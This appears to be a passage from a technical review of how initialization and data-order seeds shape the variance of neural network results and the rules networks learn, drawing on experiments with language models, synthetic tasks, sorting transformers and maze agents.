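*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents that navigate grid maps, gives a formula for this trade-off. The variance of one run's average score is

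V = σ²_seed + σ²_seed×map/m + σ²_noise/(mr)

for m maps and r attempts at each. The first term is the real difference between seeds, the second arises because different seeds find different maps hard, and the third is luck in individual attempts. More maps shrink the last two terms but leave the first unchanged. Only more runs can make an average over seeds more precise once the first term dominates.

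### Language models

In language models, too, accuracy can stay stable between runs while the errors change. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) compared ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying both seeds together. Accuracy was generally consistent, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. But the runs' agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

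In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in initialization. On HellaSwag, a test with 10,042 questions about how a passage continues, the final scores had a standard deviation of 0.12 points. Since test-set variance overstates true variance on average, the real differences were probably no larger than that. On COPA, which has only 100 questions, the standard deviation was 2.04 points.

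Jordan's shortcut formula works less well here. PIQA has two answer options, 1,838 questions and an average error of 23%, so the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.79 points, but the ten models' actual standard deviation was 0.39 points. Their errors overlapped more than the formula assumes, perhaps because pretraining never calibrated them on this kind of question. The full estimator avoids this assumption by using each item's actual error rate.

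Other benchmarks are less stable. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found large differences in accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models even when only the initialization varied, although HellaSwag was again relatively steady. Some of this may be fluctuation within a run. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on one science test varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of a single training run. Across benchmarks, this fluctuation correlated closely with the spread between initialization seeds and between order seeds. Averaging several late versions of each network before comparing seeds reduces the fluctuation.

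Real differences between fine-tuned runs can be large. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek with three seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, well above the 1.7 or so that noise from a 1,000-question test set would explain, but with only three runs its 95% confidence interval is 2.3 to 27.7. The lowest-scoring model also failed to give its answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so its low score is partly due to formatting.

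The closest parallel to Jordan's result on sketches comes from speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech language model with six seeds. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on speech like the training data, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The seed that did best on the first test did worst on Common Voice.

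To check for test-set noise, researchers enlarged a test set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings. The standard deviation across seeds of their measure of inequality between accents barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22, so the differences between runs were real. Every run started from identical weights, which rules out initialization as the cause. Switching off dropout left between 78% and 96% of the spread on the four measures they tested. That points to data order as the main cause, though they could not rule out rounding, which they did not control.

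## Experiments in which seeds decide the rule a network learns

The results on sketches and varied speech showed that runs can differ widely on unfamiliar inputs, but not which rules the networks had learned. Artificial tasks can show the learned rules more directly, because the experimenter knows the candidate rules in advance and can train hundreds of small networks with little compute. The parentheses experiment by Li and colleagues is the most useful study for comparing the two seeds, because it varied initialization and data order separately and then tested which rule each network followed.

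### Counting parentheses or checking their nesting

The networks were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and they had to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Both rules use a running total that starts at zero and, from left to right, goes up by 1 for each opening parenthesis and down by 1 for each closing one. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if the total ends at zero. The nesting rule also requires that the total never falls below zero.

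| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it can appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **( )** | 1, 2, 1, 0 | Valid | Valid | Training |
| **( (** | 1, 2, 1, 2 | Invalid | Invalid | Training |
| **( ) ) (** | 1, 0, −1, 0 | Valid | Invalid | OOD test only |

Each network trained for five passes over the same 200,000 strings. The OOD test had 1,000 strings like the one in the last row. A network that rejects them all scores 100% and follows the nesting rule, while one that accepts them all scores 0% and follows the counting rule.

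Both rules are right on every training string, so they are equally predictive in every batch and every prefix of the training order. The order seed therefore cannot make one rule look more predictive by chance, as it could with the circle and the square. If order affects which rule a network learns, it must do so by making one rule easier to learn, perhaps through the mix of short and long strings that come early.

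Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training. They used a crossed design, like the BERT grids, pairing each of five initialization seeds with each of three order seeds in all 18 settings, for a total of 270 networks.

Of the 270 networks, 66 accepted every test string and so followed the counting rule perfectly. Another 28 came close to the nesting rule by rejecting at least 90% of the strings, though only three rejected them all. A third cluster of 18 networks scored about 55% because they accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. These 18 networks labelled ordinary strings almost perfectly, but the first-symbol rule is right on only about 75% of the training strings, so they must have used a better rule on ordinary strings.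 Li and colleagues suspect that the first-symbol rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on familiar kinds of string.

Depth and weight decay influenced the outcome most. All 60 one-layer networks with weight decay learned to count, and every two-layer network with the strongest weight decay leaned towards nesting. In the other two- and three-layer settings, some networks scored above 50% and some below. A simple statistical model given only a network's depth, number of heads and weight decay ranked a random nesting network above a random non-nesting one 95% of the time. The type of network also matters. In *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, an earlier workshop paper on the same 270 transformers, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) found that LSTMs, an older design that processes one symbol at a time, consistently learned the nesting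 rule.

The seeds therefore decided the rule only where the settings did not determine it. The clearest case is the 30 one-layer networks without weight decay, of which 18 followed the first-symbol rule on the test and 12 followed the counting rule. These networks differed only in their seeds and number of attention heads, and the number of heads had no significant effect at any depth.

### What ranges over three seeds can show

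Li and colleagues measured how much the OOD score changed when they varied one seed and kept everything else the same. They had only three order seeds, so they randomly picked three of the five initialization seeds and compared the range of scores (highest minus lowest) for each type of seed. The ranges looked similar. The score often changed by at least 10 percentage points, and the largest change was over 90 points for both types. They concluded that the two seeds are equally influential.

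The changes of over 90 points show that each seed can switch the rule the network learns in at least some combinations. If only one seed determined the rule, changing the other would not affect the score.

The claim of equal influence is weaker, because a range over three runs is a rough measure. Even for normally distributed scores, its typical error is about half its size. When scores cluster near 0% and 100%, the range mostly reflects whether all three runs learned the same rule. Suppose each seed adds a random amount to a total, the sign of the total decides between two equally common rules, and initialization supplies 70% of the variance. Three initializations with the same order would then produce both rules about 60% of the time, and three orders with the same initialization would do so about 38% of the time. If both seeds contributed equally, both figures would be 50%. A few dozen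 comparisons can easily miss differences of this size, especially since in a third of the settings every network learned or leaned towards the same rule.

The ranges also include the interaction between the two seeds, as the spreads in the BERT grids did, so similar ranges don't establish that the seeds have similar main effects. Li and colleagues did not report the interaction, but they released all 270 networks, so anyone could calculate it. It would be easier to interpret than for BERT because these networks used no dropout, so the variation left after removing the main effects would contain only the interaction and any rounding noise.

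Many networks had not settled on a rule when training ended. Li and colleagues counted a network as settled if its OOD score stayed below 20% or above 80% for nearly all of the rest of its training, and only 53% met this standard. The first-symbol networks could not meet it, but they make up just 7% of the total. For many of the other unsettled networks, the final score may depend partly on when training stopped.

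### Data that favour neither rule

The parentheses experiment used the same training data for every network. *Sometimes I am a Tree* changed the data to favour one rule or the other, which makes it the closest test of what happens when the data favour both rules almost equally.

The main task was to turn English statements into questions by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front. The hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the main clause's auxiliary, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" In every training question, the first auxiliary belonged to the main clause, so both rules produced the same question.

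The researchers shifted the balance between the hierarchical and linear rules by adding a second task, in which the network repeated a statement. Some statements had a clause between the subject and its verb, like the one about the unicorn that doesn't sing, and these encouraged the hierarchical rule. Others had the extra clause at the end, and these encouraged the linear rule. Each dataset had 50,000 questions and 50,000 statements to repeat, and the researchers trained networks with the same 50 seeds on each of five mixtures.

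Every network reached perfect accuracy on ordinary questions. On the OOD test, where only the hierarchical rule was right, the results depended on the mixture of statements. When one type of statement dominated, most runs learned the rule it encouraged. When 10% of the statements encouraged the linear rule and 90% the hierarchical one, some runs ended near 100% and others near 0%, as the race model predicts near a tie. The near-tie occurred at this uneven mixture because a small share of simple statements was enough to offset a large share of complex ones.

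The rules here are tied in how easily the network learns them, not in how often they are right. The OOD scores of many runs on mixed data kept swinging, like those of the 30 runs described earlier, and only the stable runs reliably ended at 0% or 100%. An unstable run's final score depends on when training stopped as well as on the seed.

Seeds can also matter when the data favour one rule but lack variety. The researchers used only statements that encouraged the hierarchical rule and varied the number of sentence structures. With fewer than five structures, runs were stable, but the networks memorized the structures instead of learning a general rule. With between five and 20, scores were unstable and differed between seeds, and with 50 or more, the networks reliably learned the hierarchical rule. A large difference between seeds therefore does not prove that the data support two rules almost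 equally.

Each run had its own initialization and data order, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The researchers used the same 50 seeds for every data mixture, so they could check whether networks with particular seeds tended to learn the hierarchical rule regardless of the mixture. That would suggest an effect of initialization, but not conclusively, because each seed also controlled the shuffling.

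### Outcomes with two peaks

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, repeated the question task with 80 seeds per mixture and trained the networks for twice as long. They also found runs at both extremes when the data were mixed, but some networks learned the linear rule even when all the statements encouraged the hierarchical one. They suggest that this unmixed dataset may have lacked variety, which would fit the earlier result on sentence structures.

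Larger networks were individually more consistent, but the differences between seeds were more extreme. When 90% of the statements encouraged the hierarchical rule, the scores of three-layer networks formed a single cluster around 70%, which means that these networks applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Other tasks in the study show two peaks for a different reason. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each network size, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the scores split into a high cluster and a low one. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size, though results for a single seed could jump suddenly from failure to success. In these experiments a run either learns a method that extends to longer numbers or it doesn't, so they are less informative about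 a choice between two equally good features.

They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model, after replacing its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They continued training it on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with 80 random restarts per mixture. In the half-billion-parameter version, when 5% of the data came from MMLU, most runs scored close to 0% because the model did not answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU data, one group of runs still scored near 0%, while another scored at least 25%, the score for guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, every run scored about 25% or higher.

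Some researchers argue that sudden jumps like these come from all-or-nothing scoring, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues tested this by measuring the loss, which changes smoothly as a network improves, and still found two or more peaks in its distribution across seeds. The loss on ordinary training text had only one peak.

When scores across seeds have two peaks, an average over a few seeds is misleading. If 60% of runs learn one rule and score 100% while the rest score 0%, the average is 60%, which no run scored. A study with three seeds would have a 28% chance of drawing three runs with the same rule, and would then report no variation. To compare initialization seeds with data-order seeds, it would be more informative to count how often changing only one of them switches the rule. Zhao and colleagues did not separate the two, so this count can't be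 calculated from their results.

### Two ways to sort a list

Initialization alone can determine what a network learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) kept the sequence of training data fixed and changed only the starting weights. They trained transformers to sort 16 different whole numbers. Each transformer had two attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input, although one is enough for this task.

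The researchers then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, but the accuracy of others fell to about zero. The networks that still sorted had learned a single-stage algorithm that didn't use the second layer, while the others had learned a two-stage algorithm that did. This test compares how the networks work internally, which an out-of-distribution (OOD) test doesn't do.

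The two algorithms were equally accurate on lists of 16 numbers, but only the two-stage networks could sort much longer lists. The difference comes from numbers that are close together, which are more common in longer lists. If the numbers run from 1 to 128, neighbours in a sorted list of 16 are 7.6 apart on average. In a list of 64 the average gap is about 2, and in a list of 128 it is always 1. Single-stage networks fail on even short lists of consecutive numbers, but such lists almost never occur in training. In two-stage networks, the first layer mostly handles small gaps and the second layer large ones.

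When the task was to find the smallest number, single-stage networks did better than two-stage networks on long lists. With two attention heads per layer, single-stage networks trained to sort could also handle long lists, so the link between algorithm and failure on long lists is specific to very small networks.

Gatmiry and colleagues could also control which algorithm the networks learned. With 100 seeds per condition, 26% of networks learned the two-stage algorithm when both layers' starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. Raising the second layer's standard deviation to 0.013 increased this share to 100%, and raising the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to 0%. A likely explanation is that larger starting weights produce larger early gradients, so the layer with larger weights develops first, which would be a head start in the race model. If that is the first layer, it may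 solve the task before the second has learned anything useful.

This intervention shows that starting weights can determine the algorithm, but not why ordinary seeds lead to different ones. An attention layer in these networks has about 16,000 weights, so its overall scale varies by only about half a percent from seed to seed, whereas the intervention changed it by 20% to 30%. The cause is probably something more specific, such as which weights happen to be large.

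As in the other experiments, the seed mattered only within a limited range of settings. Nearly all networks learned the single-stage algorithm when the numbers went up to 64, while most learned the two-stage one when they went up to 512. Increasing the network's width, the number of values it uses to represent each number, had the opposite effect. With numbers up to 256, every network of width 32 learned the two-stage algorithm and none of width 80 did. The two algorithms were equally common at a width somewhere between 60 and 62.

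Because the data never changed between runs, the experiment can't show whether a different data order would also have changed which algorithm the network learned. Each batch contained 4,096 new lists, which should produce much less batch noise than the batches of 16 in the BERT grids. But the learning rate was 0.03, which is high for this type of optimizer and would increase the effect of any noise.

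### Agents that choose between colour and shape

In reinforcement learning, a network controls an agent that receives a reward when it succeeds, and the network learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained over 1,000 agents to reach a line in a small maze. The line was yellow in the main experiments. They tested each agent in mazes with two other objects, such as a red line and a yellow gem. An agent that goes to the gem seems to have learned the colour, and one that goes to the line seems to have learned the shape.

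In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their seed, and most went to the yellow gem. When the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents went to the line, while others still preferred the gem. Most agents remained competent, typically reaching an object in about four steps, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random.

The explanation involves colour much more than shape. The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green grid. An agent that relies on the red grid can't detect a green line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour to shape. To check this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents in mazes with black backgrounds and let them choose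 between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, though many had no strong preference. Their preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variance in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line.

On a black background the two colour grids identify the yellow line equally well, so the features are almost exactly tied, and we would expect the even split if the seed decides between them. But this explanation is incomplete, because agents trained on a red line, which appears in only one grid, still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain this.

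The researchers also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in all three grids, and searched the results of 11 tests for unusual behaviour. One agent was competent but, unlike the other 511, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. It isn't surprising that some agent was unique across so many tests, but each test used 1,000 mazes, so the strong preference was not an accident of testing. A study with five seeds would have about a 1% chance of including an agent this rare.

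Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a single seed to set both the starting weights and the training mazes, which they compare to a person's genes and environment. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether the weights or the mazes caused an agent's preference.

### When behaviour produces the training data

Using separate seeds for the weights and the mazes would help, but it would not separate the two causes as cleanly as in supervised learning, where the order seed fixes every batch before training begins. In reinforcement learning, each batch comes from the agent's own actions, which depend on its current weights.

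Suppose two agents start in the same maze with different weights. At the first junction one turns left and the other turns right, so they collect different images and possibly different rewards. Training on these different experiences makes their later choices differ more. If one agent ends up relying on the red grid and the other on the green, the starting weights caused the difference. They may have done so directly, by favouring one grid from the start, or indirectly, by leading the agents to different parts of the maze. An experiment with labelled examples in a fixed order rules out the indirect effect, because the starting weights can't change which examples a network sees.

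Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this growing divergence a cascading effect. They trained agents to play the video game Breakout, with a separate seed for each source of randomness, including the starting weights, the random moves an agent makes to explore, and the sampling of past experience for training. They then varied one source at a time, with five runs for each, and found that a single source could substantially change an agent's performance.

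Their set-up also shows that runs with the same sampling seed can train on different data. The agent keeps its recent experience in a memory and trains on random samples from it. A fixed sampling seed makes every run draw from the same positions in the memory, but once two agents have acted differently, those positions hold different experiences.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, tested whether good starting weights lead to good results. They trained pairs of agents on five simulated movement tasks, such as walking. The agents in each pair had the same starting weights and the same initial experience, collected by random actions, but everything after that was independent. The paired agents' scores were almost uncorrelated, which suggests that the starting weights had little or no main effect.

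With only ten pairs per task, though, a correlation for one task at one point in training has a standard error of about 0.33, so a modest effect could have been missed. A small main effect also does not rule out a strong interaction, in which the same weights lead to different results depending on what happens next. The scores measured reward rather than what the agents had learned to look for, and the maze agents that relied on different colour grids could all reach the yellow line. As with BERT, much of the variation came from runs that failed early because of a technical problem. Here, very large values inside the network left it with almost no gradient to learn from, and a set of fixes reduced the average standard deviation across 21 tasks to less than a third of its original value.

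*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a design that breaks the link between an agent's starting weights and its training data. An active agent learns in the usual way. A passive agent with different starting weights never acts during training and learns from the same batches as the active agent, in the same order. If experimenters trained maze agents in such pairs and the two came to rely on different colour grids, the starting weights must have caused the difference directly, because the data were identical. They could isolate the effect of the data by giving several passive agents the same starting weights and training each on the experience of a different active agent. However, passive agents often learn poorly, because their training data don't include the consequences of their own mistakes, and experimenters can tell little about which colour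 an agent has learned if it cannot find its way through a maze.

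## Why studies disagree about which seed matters more

In the parentheses experiment, either seed could switch the rule a network learned, and the two seemed about equally influential. Among researchers who varied the seeds separately on more ordinary tasks, such as classifying photographs, some conclude that initialization matters more, some that data order does, and some that neither stands out. Differences between the experiments could explain part of the disagreement. The rest may come from how researchers measured influence, because a seed that produces a large spread when varied alone can still have a small main effect.

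### The conflicting results

The case for initialization starts with *Deep Ensembles* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019). They trained image classifiers from different random initializations and counted how often two networks labeled the same test image differently. Versions of one network saved at different points in training mostly agreed, while networks from different initializations disagreed much more. But independent runs normally also use different data orders, so this comparison doesn't show that initialization alone caused the disagreement.

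Summarizing earlier research, Jordan reports that when Fort and colleagues used a learning rate below the best value, data order had less effect on disagreement than initialization did. He adds that Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, similarly found that giving all runs the same initialization reduced disagreement, but giving them the same data order did not.

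The strongest evidence that data order matters more comes from Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to predict whether a person's salary was at least $50,000. They varied only the initialization across 50 networks, only the data order across another 50, and both across a third 50. To measure fairness, they compared men and women on how often the network correctly predicted a high salary and how often it wrongly predicted one, then averaged the two differences.

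Ganesh and colleagues found that when training ended after 300 epochs, the fairness gap varied as much between networks that shared an initialization as between networks that shared neither seed, but much less between networks that shared a data order. They also tracked the gap from epoch 100 to epoch 300. It rose and fell almost in step in runs with the same data order (average correlation 0.94), but not in runs with the same initialization (0.04). Two other prediction tasks gave similar results.

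A constant difference between two runs doesn't change their correlation, so the correlation would be the same even if one initialization kept the gap two points wider throughout. But the small spread at epoch 300 makes a large constant difference unlikely.

Jordan also cites Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, as finding that order matters more than initialization. Their paper supports that reading less clearly, since it describes the variance from initialization as "on par with" the variance from order. They used 200 seeds for each source of randomness on five tasks, including image classification and BERT fine-tuning.

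Bouthillier and colleagues repeatedly drew a new training set from the available examples and tested the network on the examples left out. This resampling was the largest source of variance in their study, and initialization generally produced less than half as much. But each draw also changed the test examples, and on the three classification tasks they checked, the spread in results was close to what the size of the test set alone would produce. The result therefore doesn't show that a new training sample changes what a network learns more than a new seed does.

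Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference between any of the sources. They trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each row of this table:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Test images on which two runs disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **Initialization** | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| **Data order** | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| **Data augmentation** | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| **Rounding only** | 0.22 | 10.5% |
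| **One bit of one starting weight** | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| **All sources of randomness** | 0.26 | 10.7% |

The standard deviations are uncertain by 0.01 or 0.02 points, so most of the differences between them could be chance. Results were similar for a small language model. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word, had a standard deviation of 0.20 when the initialization varied and 0.19 when one bit of one weight varied.

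Jordan repeated the test with a slightly larger change, multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered network and the original disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for two networks with entirely different seeds. Changing only the first batch, or the numerical precision of the first step, had a similar effect.

### Why one bit can matter as much as a new seed

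A tiny change can have a large effect if training magnifies it. In one of Summers and Dinneen's examples, a single weight was changed by about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a difference of that size grew by only 0.1% per step, it would reach 1 after about 21,400 steps, less than halfway through their training runs. The actual difference grew much faster at first, since two networks that started with such a small difference were ten points apart in accuracy after three epochs.

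The two networks stop diverging once they are as different as any two independent runs. The size of the original disturbance no longer matters by then, so changing a single weight by one bit leads to the same level of disagreement as a new initialization, which changes every weight. Summers and Dinneen conclude that any source of randomness that affects the weights at all will produce at least this much variation.

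This explains why varying either seed alone can give nearly the full spread. That result does not imply that each seed causes half of the spread. Suppose the variance is V whether an experimenter varies the initialization, the order or both. By the variance identity used for the BERT grids, interaction and noise account for V + V − V = V, which is all of the variance, so both main effects are zero. Knowing only one seed would then not help us predict how a run will turn out.

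The disagreement figures support this reading. In the row for rounding, where every run had the same initialization and data order, pairs of runs still disagreed on 10.5% of images, compared with 10.7% for pairs that shared neither. Sharing both seeds therefore removed only about 2% of the disagreement.

Spreads can also be nearly equal when the main effects are not, as in the BERT grids. It is more informative to check whether runs that share a seed are more alike than runs that do not, as Ganesh and colleagues did.

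Training does not always magnify small changes this much. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear model, which has no hidden layers, no test predictions changed. On MNIST, an easy dataset of handwritten digits, pairs of networks that differed by one bit disagreed on 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when all sources of randomness varied, so larger disturbances did have a larger effect there.

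Seeds also have more influence when training is short. After short runs, Jordan's networks disagreed on about 8.5% of images when their seeds differed, and on 7.0% to 7.5% when they shared all their seeds and differed only by one altered weight. Sharing all the seeds therefore removed between 12% and 18% of the disagreement, compared with 1% after 128 epochs. After one epoch, the variance in accuracy was 25% to 40% lower when only one of initialization, order and augmentation varied than when all three did. From 32 epochs on, the variance was about the same in both cases.

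### Two recent measurements

*Pre-training under infinite compute* trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The standard deviation of their final loss was similar whether one seed varied or both did. Under the variance identity, initialization accounts for 23% of the variance, data order for 14%, and interaction and noise for 63%.

Those shares are too uncertain to show which seed matters more. Each standard deviation comes from five runs, and a variance estimated from five runs has a typical error of √(2/4), or 71%. Each seed's share is calculated by subtracting one such estimate from another, so its standard error is about 90 percentage points. The data are compatible with a dominant initialization seed, a dominant order seed, or no main effect from either.

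The same study averaged the outputs of several models. Averaging helps most when the models make different errors, so the improvement indicates how much the models differ. Varying either seed alone gave most of the benefit, and varying the data order helped somewhat more than varying the initialization. However, each model processed its data in the same order every epoch. LeDoux's experiments suggest that a repeated order can have more influence than a fresh shuffle, so this result may not apply to training that reshuffles the data each epoch.

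Dufour and colleagues ran a larger comparison using image generators, with 24 or 25 networks for each source. They scored each network by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones. Lower scores are better, and the average was about 35.

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of FID |
|---|---|
| **Everything** | 0.438 |
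| **Random noise in the training objective** | 0.336 |
| **Initialization** | 0.294 |
| **Data order** | 0.221 |
| **Rounding only** | 0.047 |

Varying the initialization seed produced a spread about a third larger than varying the data-order seed did, but the evidence for a real difference is weak. If the true spreads were equal, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in six.

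The last row shows that the one-bit result does not apply to every kind of training or every measure. Rounding alone pushed the weights of otherwise identical runs apart by 5% to 6% of their overall size, but the FID scores hardly changed. Their standard deviation of 0.047 is mostly noise from generating the test images. Each score averages ten sets of images, and the spread between sets was 0.119, which alone would give a standard deviation of 0.119/√10, or 0.038. So the seeds, rather than magnified rounding errors, caused almost all of the differences in FID.

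### When a good initialization depends on the order

Dufour and colleagues also trained image generators in a crossed design, combining each of ten initializations with each of 15 pairings of a data order and a training-noise sequence. Two of the 150 runs failed. The initialization with the best average ranked first in only five of the 15 pairings, and the one with the worst average ranked last in eight. Most initializations ranked among the top three in some pairings and among the bottom three in others.

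The rankings of the ten initializations still agreed somewhat from one pairing to another, with an average correlation of 0.36. For rankings of the 15 pairings under different initializations, the published measure of agreement implies a correlation of only about 0.02.

These correlations give a rough estimate of the main effects. Let A be the variance that initialization explains on its own, B the variance that the pairing explains, and R the remainder. If ranks behave like scores, A/(A + R) is about 0.36 and B/(B + R) is about 0.02. Initialization (A) then accounts for about 36% of the variance, order and training noise together (B) for about 1%, and the remainder (R) for 63%. With only ten initializations, initialization's true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to two thirds.

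This remainder, unlike the one in the BERT grids, must be nearly all interaction, because runs with identical seeds had almost identical scores. Training noise had the largest effect when Dufour and colleagues varied one source at a time, but in the grid, noise and data order together had almost no main effect. Noise matters a great deal, but whether a particular sequence of it helps or hurts depends on the initialization.

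Results of this kind are easy to misread. Dufour and colleagues found that the standard deviation fell by 33% when they fixed the data order and the training noise and let the initialization vary. At one point, however, they mistakenly write that fixing the initialization alone removed only 33% of the variation.

One-at-a-time designs can even rank the seeds in the wrong order. Suppose that four combinations of seeds give these scores:

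| | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Initialization 1** | 80 | 90 |
| **Initialization 2** | 80 | 70 |

An experimenter who uses order 1 and initialization 1 as the fixed values finds that changing the initialization has no effect and changing the order adds ten points, so order seems to be the only seed that matters. Another experimenter, who fixes order 2 instead, finds that the initialization changes the score by 20 points and the order changes it by ten. In the full grid, both orders average 80, while the initializations average 85 and 75. Only initialization has a main effect, the opposite of the first experimenter's conclusion.

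Some of the conflict between studies may come from which seeds the experimenters happened to fix. When varying one seed, Summers and Dinneen kept the others at one arbitrary value, and Bouthillier and colleagues kept them at their initial values. Using 100 or 200 runs gives a precise estimate of the spread in results, but only for those fixed values. Pecher and colleagues avoided this problem by averaging over many settings of the other factors.

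### Learning rate and training length

A simple calculation shows how learning rate and training length could change which seed matters more. Imagine a single weight w that training pulls towards zero, its best value. Each step moves it part of the way there, and each batch adds some noise:

w(t+1) = (1 − ηh) · w(t) + η · ξ(t)

Here η is the learning rate, h is the strength of the pull and ξ(t) is the noise from batch t. Two runs with the same order get the same noise, so they can differ only because of their starting weights. The difference between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh at each step. If the starting weights have variance σ₀², the variance from initialization after t steps is σ₀²(1 − ηh)^(2t). The variance from order starts at zero and rises towards about ησ²/(2h), where σ² is the variance of the batch noise.

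When h, σ and σ₀ all equal 1 and the learning rate is 0.01, initialization causes most of the variance for the first 264 steps, and order causes most of it after that. With a learning rate of 0.001, the change comes only after about 3,800 steps. A study with a low learning rate or short training would therefore find that initialization matters more than order, and a higher learning rate or longer training would reverse the result.

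In this calculation, training gradually erases differences in the starting weights. In Summers and Dinneen's networks it magnified them. Three kinds of behaviour would lead to three different conclusions:

| What training does to a difference between runs | Runs that share only an initialization | Runs that share only an order | What an experimenter would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaves it about the same** | End up alike | End up different | Initialization matters more |
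| **Erases it** | End up different | End up alike | Order matters more |
| **Magnifies it** | End up different | End up different | Neither stands out |

The result that Jordan attributes to Fort and colleagues fits the top row because it came from a low learning rate. The race model also predicts that small steps make initialization matter more. The fairness results fit the middle row, and Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 results fit the bottom row.

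There is little direct evidence about learning rate. When Ganesh and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, the correlation between runs that shared an initialization fell from 0.04 to 0.00. Reducing the batch size from 128 to 16 had the same effect. Both changes are in the expected direction, but initialization had almost no influence to begin with. Testing a lower learning rate or a larger batch would be more useful, but Ganesh and colleagues do not report results for either because the networks had trouble converging within 300 epochs.

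In Jordan's experiments, the separate contributions of the seeds faded as training went on, but training length alone cannot explain why the studies disagree. Ganesh and colleagues trained for 300 epochs and found that order dominated, while Summers and Dinneen trained for 500 epochs and found no difference. Long training can apparently either erase the effect of the starting weights or magnify every disturbance, depending on the network and the task.

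### Whether the latest batches decide the result

If training erases old differences, it should also erase the effects of old batches, so that only the most recent ones matter. To test this, Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved networks from 50 runs with different seeds and trained them further on the same sequence of batches. The longer the shared sequence, the more similar the networks' fairness gaps became, and much of this change happened within one epoch (1,070 batches). A sequence taken from the end of an unusually fair epoch made all the networks fairer, and one from an unusually unfair epoch made them less fair.

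They could also choose the result in advance by rearranging one epoch so that its final batches contained a chosen ratio of high-salary to low-salary women. The epoch still contained the same examples, but the new order shifted the network's accuracy from one group to another, with relatively little effect on overall accuracy unless the ratio was extreme.

These changes are temporary. The fairness gap varied about as much between epochs of one run as between the final networks of 200 runs, and a network with a wide gap at epoch 299 could have a narrow one at epoch 300. So data order may dominate this result because it determines when each network's fluctuations occur, not because it gives networks lasting preferences for different features.

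Other experiments found that earlier disturbances matter more. When Jordan altered one weight during training, the final predictions changed more the earlier he did it. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically at first, then let the randomness differ. After 50 identical epochs out of 500, the final accuracies still varied nearly as much as if the runs had differed from the start. The spread narrowed gradually as they lengthened the identical phase.

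Different learning-rate schedules might explain why these findings disagree. Jordan reduced the learning rate to zero by the end of training, and Summers and Dinneen also reduced theirs as training went on. Late batches then move the weights very little, and a late disturbance has few steps left to grow. Ganesh and colleagues report a single learning rate of 0.001. If they kept it constant, the last batches could move the weights as much as the first. None of these experiments compared the two schedules directly.

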